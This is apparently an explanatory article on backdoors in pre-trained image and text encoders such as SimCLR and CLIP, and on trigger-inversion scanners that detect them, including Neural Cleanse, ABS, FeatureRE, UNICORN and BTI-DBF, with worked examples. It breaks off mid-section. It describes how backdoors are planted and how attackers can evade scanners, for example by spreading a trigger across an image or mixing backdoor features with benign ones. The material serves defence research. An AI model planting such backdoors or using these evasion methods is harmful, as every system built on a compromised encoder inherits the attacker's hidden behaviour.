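# Finding backdoor triggers in pre-trained encoders through their feature space

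## Encoders, backdoors and what trigger inversion looks for

An encoder is a model that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector, called an embedding, that other models can use. A model's feature space is made up of the vectors it computes, internally or as output, as opposed to the space of pixels or words. Training a large encoder is expensive, so most developers download one and build their own classifier, search tool or image generator on top of it.

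A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works as expected until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. When an encoder is shared, every system that relies on it may inherit the backdoor. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, point out that downstream users typically cannot see the training data or procedure. Trigger inversion suits these users because it starts from the finished model and computes a trigger that would activate a backdoor in it.

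### Training without labels

A conventional image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled by hand. Self-supervised training does without the labels and takes its learning signal from the data itself. In contrastive learning, the form that matters most here, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to inputs that belong together and dissimilar embeddings to inputs that do not. "Similar" usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

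sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

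Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, showed how plain images can supply the pairs. Their method, SimCLR, takes a batch of N images and alters each one twice at random, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. Two altered views of one image form a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch serve as negatives. For a positive pair (i, j) the loss is

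ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], with the sum over all k ≠ i

The z's are the vectors for the views, and τ, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With two images there are four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. When τ is 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for each negative gives a loss of about 0.34. If the partner's similarity is also 0.1, the loss rises to about 1.10. Training lowers the loss over millions of images. The colour distortion matters because two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues suspected that a network could match pairs on colour alone and learn little else. A small extra network, the projection head, computes the z's during training. Developers discard it afterwards and keep the encoder underneath.

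CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, instead pairs images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. Training raises the N entries for real pairs and lowers the other N² − N. As a result, an image and a sentence that describes it have similar embeddings in a space shared by both encoders.

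SimCLR trains encoders without class labels, and CLIP uses only captions as supervision. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that images of the same class still tend to cluster in an encoder's feature space. This clustering makes the encoder useful for classification.

### Two ways to use an encoder

A developer with some labelled images can fit a linear classifier to the encoder's embeddings of those images, leaving the encoder unchanged. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, using a separate set of weights, and it picks the class with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy this way with SimCLR on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes.

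Zero-shot classification needs a text encoder but no labelled images. The developer writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class and embeds it. The classifier then assigns each image to the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues obtained 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. They noted that the result has the form of a linear classifier, with the text embeddings as its weights. On most datasets, zero-shot classification trailed a fully supervised linear classifier on the same features by 10 to 25 percentage points.

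The two uses look alike mathematically, but only a trained linear classifier has a fixed list of classes that a security scanner can examine one by one. Feng and colleagues stress that in the zero-shot case there is no concrete classifier to scan.

### What a backdoor does to an encoder

Write f for the clean encoder, f\* for the backdoored one, x for an ordinary image, x ⊕ e for the same image with trigger e, and r for the attack target, the thing whose embedding triggered inputs are to imitate. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, gave the attacker two goals:

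- Effectiveness: f\*(x ⊕ e) ≈ f(r). Any input with the trigger gets roughly the embedding of the attack target.
- Utility: f\*(x) ≈ f(x). Clean inputs keep roughly their old embeddings.

If r is a photograph of a truck, a ship with the trigger in its corner gets a truck-like embedding. A downstream classifier will then classify the ship as a truck, even if it was trained only on clean data. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that the downstream classifier assigned to the attacker's class) was 99%. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 1% in most of their cases, so ordinary accuracy tests will miss the problem. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) explain in *DeDe* that the misbehaviour occurs only when a backdoored encoder receives a triggered input.

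Neither goal involves a label. The attack targets a location in the feature space, which corresponds to a class only once someone builds a downstream classifier that assigns one to it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the attack as changing the geometry of the embeddings, not only a decision boundary. I expect most of the difficulty for defenders to stem from this, since the earlier methods they build on all begin by picking a label.

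*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) distinguishes two positions from which an attacker can reach these goals. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker sets the training objective and can aim at both goals directly. Jia and colleagues considered a dishonest provider, or a third party who alters a clean encoder and republishes it. In a poisoning-only attack, the attacker adds altered samples to the training data but does not control the training.

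An attacker who can only poison the training data has less control. Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied this attack on image-text training in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. A false label in supervised learning teaches the model the false class, whereas a false pair in contrastive learning can only pull an image and a text together, and training may move the text's embedding instead of the image's. Even if the image's embedding moves, the attack succeeds only if a later classifier misclassifies the image. Altering only 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million pairs still gave a 50% success rate against zero-shot classifiers, and triggered images had a pairwise similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for natural images. Some of the poisoned encoders misled a zero-shot classifier but not a linear one, and Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

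Results for image-only training are weaker. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues added a patch to a small fraction of the unlabelled images and produced many false positives for the target category. But when Feng and colleagues tried the attack, its success rate stayed below 10%. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) also reports that earlier attacks on self-supervised models were much less effective than attacks on supervised ones.

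Feng and colleagues describe an attacker who adds samples to the training set, but they built 297 of their 333 backdoored test encoders with the BadEncoder procedure, in which the attacker controls training. Their detection rates therefore mostly apply to this stronger attacker.

Attack targets also differ. An image target is a particular picture, so its embedding is a single vector. A text target is usually a label such as "truck", which fits many captions ("a photo of a truck", "a good photo of the truck") and so corresponds to a small group of vectors. The trigger may also be visual or textual. Feng and colleagues use "Text-on-Pair" for a visual trigger with a text target, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, use it for a textual trigger with an image target. It is therefore safer to state the trigger and the target each time.

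### What trigger inversion computes

Trigger inversion solves for the unknown trigger by optimization. The defender keeps the model fixed and adds a candidate trigger, random at first, to every input in a clean dataset. The dataset is called a shadow dataset when it stands in for the encoder's own training data. A loss measures how closely the model's outputs resemble those of an active backdoor, and the defender uses its gradient to adjust the candidate. After many rounds, the defender has a trigger that works on this model, whether or not anyone planted it, and uses some statistic of the result to decide whether the model is backdoored. The recovered trigger need not match the planted one, because Feng and colleagues aim only to tell backdoored encoders from clean ones.

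Every trigger inversion method requires choosing what to vary, what the loss should measure, and which statistic to use to decide whether a model has a backdoor. The table lists three combinations of these choices, starting with Neural Cleanse, a scanner for labelled classifiers.

| Method | What it varies | What the loss measures | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Pixels | Whether inputs receive a given label | An unusually small trigger for one label |
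| Feng and colleagues | Pixels | Similarity between the embeddings of different triggered images | Trigger size relative to the largest possible input |
| Wang and colleagues | An input vector | Mainly similarity between the output vectors of all tokens in a text | Similarity, departure from the normal output, and curvature |

Gradient search suits pixels because their values are continuous and can be changed in small steps. Words are discrete, and a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵏ possible triggers of length k. Wang and colleagues therefore vary an input vector, the continuous vector that represents a token at the first layer of a language encoder. Other methods search over the internal features of a labelled classifier.

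For a classifier, the defender can pick a class and search for a trigger that makes the model assign every input to it. An encoder has no classes, so the search needs a loss based on some property of the embeddings. Most often, the loss assumes that triggered inputs have similar embeddings. An attacker who reached the target while keeping those embeddings spread out would make this loss less effective.

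A trigger search can also succeed on a clean model, so the statistic used to decide whether a model is backdoored matters. Trigger size is used on the assumption that a planted shortcut needs only a small change to the input, while a clean encoder needs a large one. Success rate is how often the recovered trigger produces the attacker's result. ABS, another scanner for classifiers, flags a model when this rate exceeds 0.88. Curvature describes how the loss changes around the solution. Wang and colleagues found smooth, symmetric basins around the vectors they recovered from backdoored models and irregular surfaces around those from benign ones.

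### Why an output vector is not enough

Searching the output space directly for the attacker's vector would leave the encoder out of the calculation, because the output vector itself would be free to vary. The search could then return any vector, with no gradient through the model to test whether all triggered inputs map to it. Some vectors may be ones that no real input produces.

Finding the target vector would not show that the encoder has a backdoor either. A clean encoder should output a truck's embedding for a picture of a truck, but it should not output that embedding for a picture of a ship because of a patch in the corner. Showing a backdoor therefore requires finding an input change that produces the vector across many unrelated inputs.

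Working backwards from the vector to such an input is hard. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, while the SimCLR encoder described above outputs 2,048, so many images can share nearly the same embedding. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, call the task an underdetermined inverse problem and found faithful reconstruction from the embedding alone extremely difficult. A reconstruction is also likely to reveal the backdoor's target but not its trigger. In an example from Hou and colleagues, an image of a cat with the trigger receives an embedding in the airplane region, and an image reconstructed from that region will probably show an airplane.

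Both teams use this by comparing an incoming image with its reconstruction and flagging a mismatch. That can catch a triggered input when it arrives, but it does not recover the trigger beforehand. Trigger inversion has to work in the forward direction, changing the input and measuring the encoder's output.

A recovered input vector meets part of this demand because the encoder does process it, but it may not correspond to any actual word. Wang and colleagues also recovered vectors with backdoor-like effects from OpenAI's official CLIP model, which they assume has no planted backdoor. They call these natural backdoor features and added the curvature test to filter them out.

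## Searching pixels label by label, and what fails without labels

Neural Cleanse tests each label of a classifier in turn as the possible attack target. According to *UNICORN* (2023), most trigger inversion methods build on it. It needs only the finished model and some correctly labelled clean images. It also identifies the attacker's target label and produces a working trigger, which the defender can use to repair the model. If the same search worked on a classifier trained on top of an encoder, encoders would not need a separate method.

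### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (a different team from that of *Assimilation Matters*), start from a consequence of planting a backdoor. If a trigger T sends every image to label t, then a change no larger than T is enough to move any image to t. Reaching a clean label usually takes a larger change, because it has to outweigh the features that the images already have. Writing δ for the smallest change that moves all images to a given label:

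δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ the smallest δ(all → i) among the other labels i

The defender does not know t or T, but can estimate δ for every label and look for one that is far too small.

To make this a problem that gradient descent can solve, Wang and colleagues split the trigger into a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The triggered image is

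x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a pixel of brightness 100, a pattern value of 250 and a mask value of 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Attackers at the time used masks of only 0s and 1s, but a continuous mask lets the defender shrink a trigger by following a gradient.

For one candidate label y, the search minimises

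ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over many clean images x. Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is close to 0 when the classifier gives y a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, so a solid 4 × 4 square counts as 16. The constant λ sets the price of a large trigger. With a low price the search finds something that works but covers much of the image, and with a high price it may find nothing that works. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still moves more than 99% of the clean images to y.

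The defender then repeats the search for every label, which yields one trigger and one mask size per label. On a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing the searches only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison.

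### The anomaly index

A mask size means little by itself, since it depends on the image resolution and on how different the classes look. Neural Cleanse therefore compares each label with the others in the same model. Suppose a ten-label classifier gives these mask sizes:

20, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110

The median is 96.5. The distances from the median are 76.5, 8.5, 6.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 13.5, and the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation, is 6. The anomaly index of a label is its distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times this deviation. For the label with size 20:

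76.5 / (1.4826 × 6) ≈ 8.6

The constant 1.4826 makes the scaled deviation match the standard deviation when the trigger sizes follow a normal distribution, so an index of 2 is roughly two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. If the largest size were 130 instead of 110, that label would score 3.8, but they would ignore it because a large trigger does not suggest a shortcut.

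Medians are useful here because one extreme value hardly moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 20 would inflate the standard deviation it is measured against and would score less than 3. The index also depends entirely on differences between labels. If the 20 were 85, the median and the deviation from it would stay the same, but the smallest value would score only 1.3 and the model would pass as clean.

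### Results on classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers, four they had poisoned themselves and two the inventors of another attack had shared. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The scan was less precise at identifying which labels were infected. In the face model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one.

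The recovered triggers moved at least 97.5% of images to the attacker's label, slightly more than the planted ones. In the four models Wang and colleagues had poisoned, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the other two, it appeared somewhere else and was much smaller. One had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the planted trigger. The recovered triggers could still be used to repair the models. Wang and colleagues stamped them on a fifth of a small clean training sample, kept the correct labels and trained each model briefly on the result. The planted triggers then succeeded less than 7% of the time, and classification accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

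The method is weaker when the infected label no longer stands out. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels, the index fell below 2 once the planted square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. It also became unreliable when more than eight labels had their own backdoors, because small masks were no longer exceptions. In that experiment, the search still recovered the right trigger for every infected label, and only the comparison between labels failed.

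### ABS and Pixel

Gradient search can also find the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor that made a classifier label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding a pattern that probably represented a wing. Both patterns lead to the airplane label, but the wing is a real feature of the class and may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels. For triggers covering 6% of a small image, the detection rate also fell with less data, from about 67% with 50,000 images to 20% with one image per label.

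ABS first runs a clean image through the classifier, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer at their observed values, and records the score of each label. It flags the neuron if some range of activation raises one label's score well above the rest, regardless of the clean image used. Neurons that represent ordinary features often raise the scores of several labels at once, so ABS ranks neurons by how much more they raise the score of their top label than that of the runner-up.

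The second step computes an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron into that range. ABS reports a backdoor if the pattern also sends clean images of other classes to the suspected label, and it uses the pattern's success rate as its score. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and, with one image per label, detected over 90% of the backdoored ones in most settings. They assume a single neuron is enough to raise the target label. An attacker could break that assumption by spreading the backdoor over a group of interacting neurons.

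Tao, Shen and colleagues (*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, 2022) kept the search in pixel space but removed the mask. The mask multiplies the pattern in the formula for x′, so where the mask is near 0, changing the pattern barely changes the image and the pattern gets almost no gradient. They found that multiplying the two leaves the search with many local optima and many faint changes that it cannot remove without making the trigger less successful.

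Their method, Pixel, gives each pixel two variables, one for brightening and one for darkening. Each passes through a tanh curve, which is flat at both ends:

change = ½(tanh(b₁) + 1) · max − ½(tanh(b₂) + 1) · max

Here max is the largest possible pixel value. A wide range of b values gives almost no change, so a pixel can stay unchanged, but the curve's slope allows it to move again if that lowers the loss. With a single tanh for both directions, "no change" would be at the steepest part of the curve, and pixels would tend to drift to one extreme or the other.

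Tao and colleagues tested a normally trained classifier by searching for a trigger that would make it label planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's trigger changed 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images, while Pixel's changed 39 and succeeded on 83%. A stronger optimiser can therefore shrink the triggers of clean labels too, and detection still depends on the difference in size between those triggers and the infected label's trigger.

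### Scanning an encoder through a classifier

A defender can apply all three tools to an encoder by freezing it, training a classifier on its embeddings and scanning the combined model. This model maps pixels to labels like an ordinary classifier, and gradients pass through both parts. If the encoder gives triggered images the embedding of a truck, and the classifier has a truck label, the scan should find an unusually small trigger for that label.

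This works well when the defender happens to have the right task. Feng and colleagues tried it on ten backdoored encoders whose attack target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They trained the classifiers on SVHN itself. Neural Cleanse missed one encoder and ABS missed none.

An encoder's publisher, or a site that hosts it, does not know which task to choose. Feng and colleagues studied this problem on one encoder, trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) and backdoored with the same kind of target. They built three classifiers on it, for STL-10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and SVHN, which is the only one of the three datasets that contains the digit.

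Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise in *SSL-Cleanse* with two poisoning-only attacks on encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target. One was SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. The other was CTRL, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, whose trigger is pervasive (spread faintly over the whole image). The table gives the scores from both trials.

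| Backdoor in the encoder | Classifier's task | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: a digit one | SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Target: a digit one | STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Target: a digit one | GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target: airplane | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target: airplane | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target: airplane | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
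| CTRL, target: airplane | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| CTRL, target: airplane | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL, target: airplane | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Feng and colleagues attribute their two misses to the classifier having no class for the attack target. The target is an image of the digit one. On SVHN, its embedding lies among those of other images of that digit, so the trigger pushes images firmly into that label and its mask comes out small. A traffic-sign classifier has no label for the digit. If no label has an unusually small trigger, the anomaly index can't reveal the backdoor, as when 85 replaced 20 in the worked example.

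This explanation is probably right but incomplete. A linear classifier assigns every embedding to some class, even the embedding of a digit that was not in its training data. If all triggered images had the same embedding, they would all receive the same traffic-sign label, and a scan should find a small trigger for that label. The scan may have missed the trigger because the digit's embedding lies near the boundary between several signs, so that slight differences between triggered images change their labels. The classes that triggered images received on STL-10 and GTSRB would help settle this, but Feng and colleagues left the attack success rate blank for both tasks.

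A missing class cannot explain all of the later results, because both scanners also missed the backdoor on STL-10, which has an airplane class. For SSL-Backdoor, a weak attack is a more likely cause. Zheng and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 37% on STL-10 and 48% on CIFAR-10 for this kind of encoder. The inequality behind Neural Cleanse holds only if the planted trigger works on nearly every image. When the trigger works on one image in three, the search has to add pixels until 99% of the images change label, and the mask may end up no smaller than the masks for clean labels.

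CTRL was stronger, with success rates between 60% and 82% on CIFAR-10 depending on how Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder. Both scanners still missed it on CIFAR-10, where the classifier includes the target class. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being spread across the whole image. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask over all pixels, so a faint change everywhere can count as a large one. A mask value of 0.1 at every pixel of a 32 × 32 image adds up to about 102, slightly more than a solid 10 × 10 patch. A classifier trained with labels from the start would have the same problem, so it is not evidence about encoders in particular.

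### How far the trials go

The two trials appear to cover three backdoored encoders and nine classifiers, with one score from each scanner per classifier. Several detections were narrow: 2.18 and 2.05 against a threshold of 2, and 0.89 against 0.88. Neural Cleanse's result can depend on its random start, so a second run might have put the 2.05 below the threshold. Neither trial includes scores for classifiers built on clean encoders, so they do not show how often the scanners would raise false alarms in this use. The trials show that a low score on one task does not rule out a backdoor in the encoder, but establishing a general detection rate requires the much larger comparisons between supervised and label-free detectors.

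Scanning an encoder only for a developer's current application may be too narrow, even if the developer has no other. If the task lacks the attacker's target class, the attacker cannot obtain the intended label there, but triggered images may still be misclassified as something else, and the developer may later reuse the encoder for another task. Zheng and colleagues also want to catch a backdoored encoder before it spreads to many users, which requires a test that does not depend on any one user's task.

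Training the classifier on a very broad dataset might help, because one of its classes would more often resemble the attack target, but neither trial tested this. It would require labels for every class, and Neural Cleanse needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Even for the three small tasks, Feng and colleagues spent between 15 and 60 minutes training each classifier before they could scan it. They add that the labelled data for a real application may be private.

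Another supervised method trains a detector on examples of clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues note that MNTD, one such detector, would require 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders. At their figure of 48 hours to produce one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning, the backdoored encoders alone would take about 11 years on a single machine.

For zero-shot use, where there is no trained classifier to scan, some later methods use sentences or clusters of images in place of labels. Without labels or a substitute for them, the anomaly index has no median trigger size to compare against. A defender could still search for one trigger per encoder and measure its size, but would have to use other encoders to decide what size is suspicious.

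## Searching the features of a labelled classifier

Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern put the same colours in the same places in every image, but many triggers change each pixel in a way that depends on the image. A colour filter computes each pixel's new colour from its old one, the WaNet attack warps the whole image slightly, and a style trigger repaints the image in a different style.

Some filters fit the formula. A filter that fades an image by turning brightness b into 0.8b + 40 is the same as a mask of 0.2 and a pattern of 200 at every pixel. Like CTRL's faint trigger, it counts as large because it changes every pixel. A filter that raises contrast, such as 1.2b − 20, doesn't fit because it would need a mask of −0.2, and mask values can't be negative.

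The alternative is to look for the trigger in the model's internal features. If a classifier reacts to a filter on any photograph, its features probably represent the filter in much the same way each time. FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and a method based on neural activations, all designed for labelled classifiers, use this idea.

### FeatureRE

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE. (This is a different team from those behind Neural Cleanse and *Assimilation Matters*.) FeatureRE splits a classifier in two, normally at its last convolutional layer. The lower part A turns an image x into features a = A(x), and the upper part B turns the features into a label.

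To see what triggers do to these features, they backdoored ResNet18 classifiers with six different attacks and picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Most triggered images gave these neurons a similar overall level of activation, whatever else they showed. Clean images did not. Wang and colleagues conclude that triggered images share a region of feature space:

H = { a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t }

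Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, m is a mask over features instead of pixels, and t holds the feature values that the trigger produces. Suppose a layer has four features, the mask is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trigger values are (0, 0, 7, 3). A cat image with the trigger might have features (5, 1, 7, 3), and a ship image with the trigger might have (0, 4, 7, 3). Both vectors are in H because their last two features match the trigger values, and B should give both the attacker's label.

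The plots supporting this observation show only the length of the selected activations. Different vectors can have the same length. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. The detection results are therefore better evidence for the shared region than the plots.

A defender could search for m and t directly, but features have no natural limits like the 0 to 255 of a pixel, and the search might return values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains an image-editing network F (a U-Net, which takes an image and returns one of the same size) and computes t from the edited images. For a candidate label y, it minimises

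ℓ(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y), where t is the mean of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images

under three constraints:

- ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ 0.15. The edited image stays close to the original, measured by mean squared error on preprocessed pixels.
- std(m ⊙ A(F(x))) ≤ 0.25. The masked features take nearly the same values in every edited image, which keeps the images near H.
- ‖m‖ ≤ 5% of the feature space. The trigger occupies only a few features.

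The search varies the weights of F and the feature mask, and measures both the features and the resulting label. Each round updates F and then m, and adds a penalty for any constraint that the current solution breaks. The appendix to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* gives a limit of 400 rounds for each pair of source and target labels. FeatureRE counts a search as successful if putting t into the features of clean images makes the classifier label more than 80% of them as y. This threshold is absolute, so FeatureRE, unlike the anomaly index, does not need to compare a label with the others. It uses a separate test to exclude patterns that would also fool an ordinary model.

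Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers for each of four attacks, and gave the defender ten clean images per class. FeatureRE flagged all 20 backdoored models with a patch trigger, 18 with a filter, 18 with a warp and 19 with a trigger that a network generates separately for each image. It also flagged one clean model in each test. ABS flagged 18, 13, 11 and 3 backdoored models respectively, with no false alarms. FeatureRE's advantage was therefore almost entirely on triggers that are not fixed patches. In a much smaller test on ImageNet, FeatureRE caught four of five backdoored models.

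The cut works best late in the network. Average accuracy over the four attacks was 86.5% with a cut at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% with a cut at the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to deeper layers keeping different features more separate.

An attacker who controls training can reduce that separation. Wang and colleagues added a loss term that mixes backdoor features with benign ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary patch backdoor, but a user who doesn't know what accuracy to expect could easily miss that difference. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found that feature-space inversion relies too much on backdoor features that are easy to tell from benign ones. It adds adversarial noise to the model's weights to bring out the backdoor.

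### UNICORN

*UNICORN*, by most of the same team, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them after recoding the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The function φ maps an image into another space, and φ⁻¹ maps it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. If φ separates brightness from tint, a sepia filter amounts to replacing the tint values with fixed ones, even though it changes every pixel differently. The formula can describe patches, faint patterns, filters, warps and reductions in the number of colour levels, given a suitable φ for each.

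The defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger calls for, so the search learns it. One U-Net, P, stands in for φ and another, Q, for its inverse. The search varies both networks, the mask and the pattern to make the classifier assign x′ to a candidate label. The space that P creates is a recoding of the input, not the classifier's own feature space. Four constraints keep the search from finding just any transformation that works:

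- ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01, so mapping an image there and back returns nearly the same image.
- ‖m‖ < 10% of the recoded space, so P has to gather the trigger's effect into a small share of the coordinates.
- SSIM(x′, x) > 0.85, where SSIM is a score of how alike two images look.
- ℓ(g(m′ ⊙ h(x′), (1 − m′) ⊙ h(z)), y) < 0.5, where h and g are the lower and upper parts of the classifier, m′ is a mask over its features and z is a different clean image.

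The last constraint requires the classifier to still assign the attacker's label when the suspected trigger features from a triggered image, such as a cat, are combined with the remaining features from a clean image, such as a ship. In one classifier with a planted patch, the attack success rate was still 95.3% after the remaining features were replaced with those of 100 random clean images. Removing this constraint from UNICORN's search on another architecture lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 94% to 65%.

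Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the recovered triggers succeeded on 95.6% of test images on average. A CIFAR-10 scan took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that scanning takes even longer if an attack affects only one source class. Ten classes make 90 source-target pairs, each of which may need its own two U-Nets.

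*UNICORN* also includes a test on encoders, which have no label y to target. The test used a CIFAR-10 encoder backdoored by BadEncoder, with a white square as the trigger. It replaced the classification loss with similarity to a reference image's embedding, so that the search looked for a trigger that gives every image roughly that embedding. With airplane, truck and horse as the target classes, the recovered triggers succeeded on 97.0% of images in a downstream STL-10 classifier, compared with 97.9% for the planted triggers. The recovered patch looked similar to the planted one and appeared in the same corner.

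This test still needed a target, since the reference images came from the classes the attacker had chosen, which a defender would not normally know. The results show that a defender who can guess the target can recover a working trigger without a classifier. This is useful, but it is not a label-free detector, and the results do not show how often the same search would succeed on a clean encoder. The test also made little use of the learned map because the trigger was a simple square.

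### BTI-DBF

FeatureRE and UNICORN both have to guess which features belong to a backdoor that the defender knows nothing about. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the benign features, because the defender has clean images that show what those are. Their method, BTI-DBF, treats the convolutional layers as the lower part Sₐ and the fully connected layers as the upper part S_b. It looks for the mask m that minimises

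Σ [ ℓ(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(S_b(Sₐ(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y) ]

In this formula, y is the correct label of the clean image x. A good mask keeps enough features to classify the image correctly, while the features it leaves out classify it badly. The defender needs correct labels for the clean images but does not need a candidate for the attacker's label.

BTI-DBF then trains a generator G, again a U-Net, to edit images so that their benign features stay the same and the remaining ones change as much as possible:

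minimise Σ ( ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(Sₐ(x) − Sₐ(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ ), with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

Suppose an image has features (4, 3, 0.5, 0.2) and the first two are benign. An edit that gives (4, 2.8, 6, 5) changes the benign part by 0.2 and the rest by 7.3, so its loss is 0.2 − 7.3 = −7.1. An edit that mostly damages the image might give (3, 2, 1, 0.5), with changes of about 1.4 and 0.6 and a loss of about 0.8. The search favours the first edit because its loss is lower, and it uses no target label. The defender then finds the attacker's chosen label by passing the edited images through the whole classifier and taking the most common prediction.

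This removes the loop over labels and most of the running time. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds, less than a third of the time taken by Pixel, the next fastest method compared, and less than a twentieth of the time taken by UNICORN. It saves more time on datasets with more classes.

To measure fidelity, Xu and colleagues compared the features of images with recovered triggers to those of images with the planted ones. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, the distance was 7.8 with BTI-DBF, 18.3 with UNICORN and 22.5 with FeatureRE. Neural Cleanse, a plain pixel search, reached 8.2, so BTI-DBF's gain over it on patches is small. For warps, the distances were 0.15 with BTI-DBF, 0.41 with Neural Cleanse, 0.50 with UNICORN and 0.85 with FeatureRE.

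However, a trigger can be close to the planted one and still not work. When the attack generated a trigger for each image, Neural Cleanse's triggers were within 0.09 of the planted ones but usually led to the wrong label. Xu and colleagues therefore also counted how often the classifier gave the edited images the attacker's label. For each attack, they ran each method five times on each of ten backdoored classifiers, so every entry in the table covers 50 trials.

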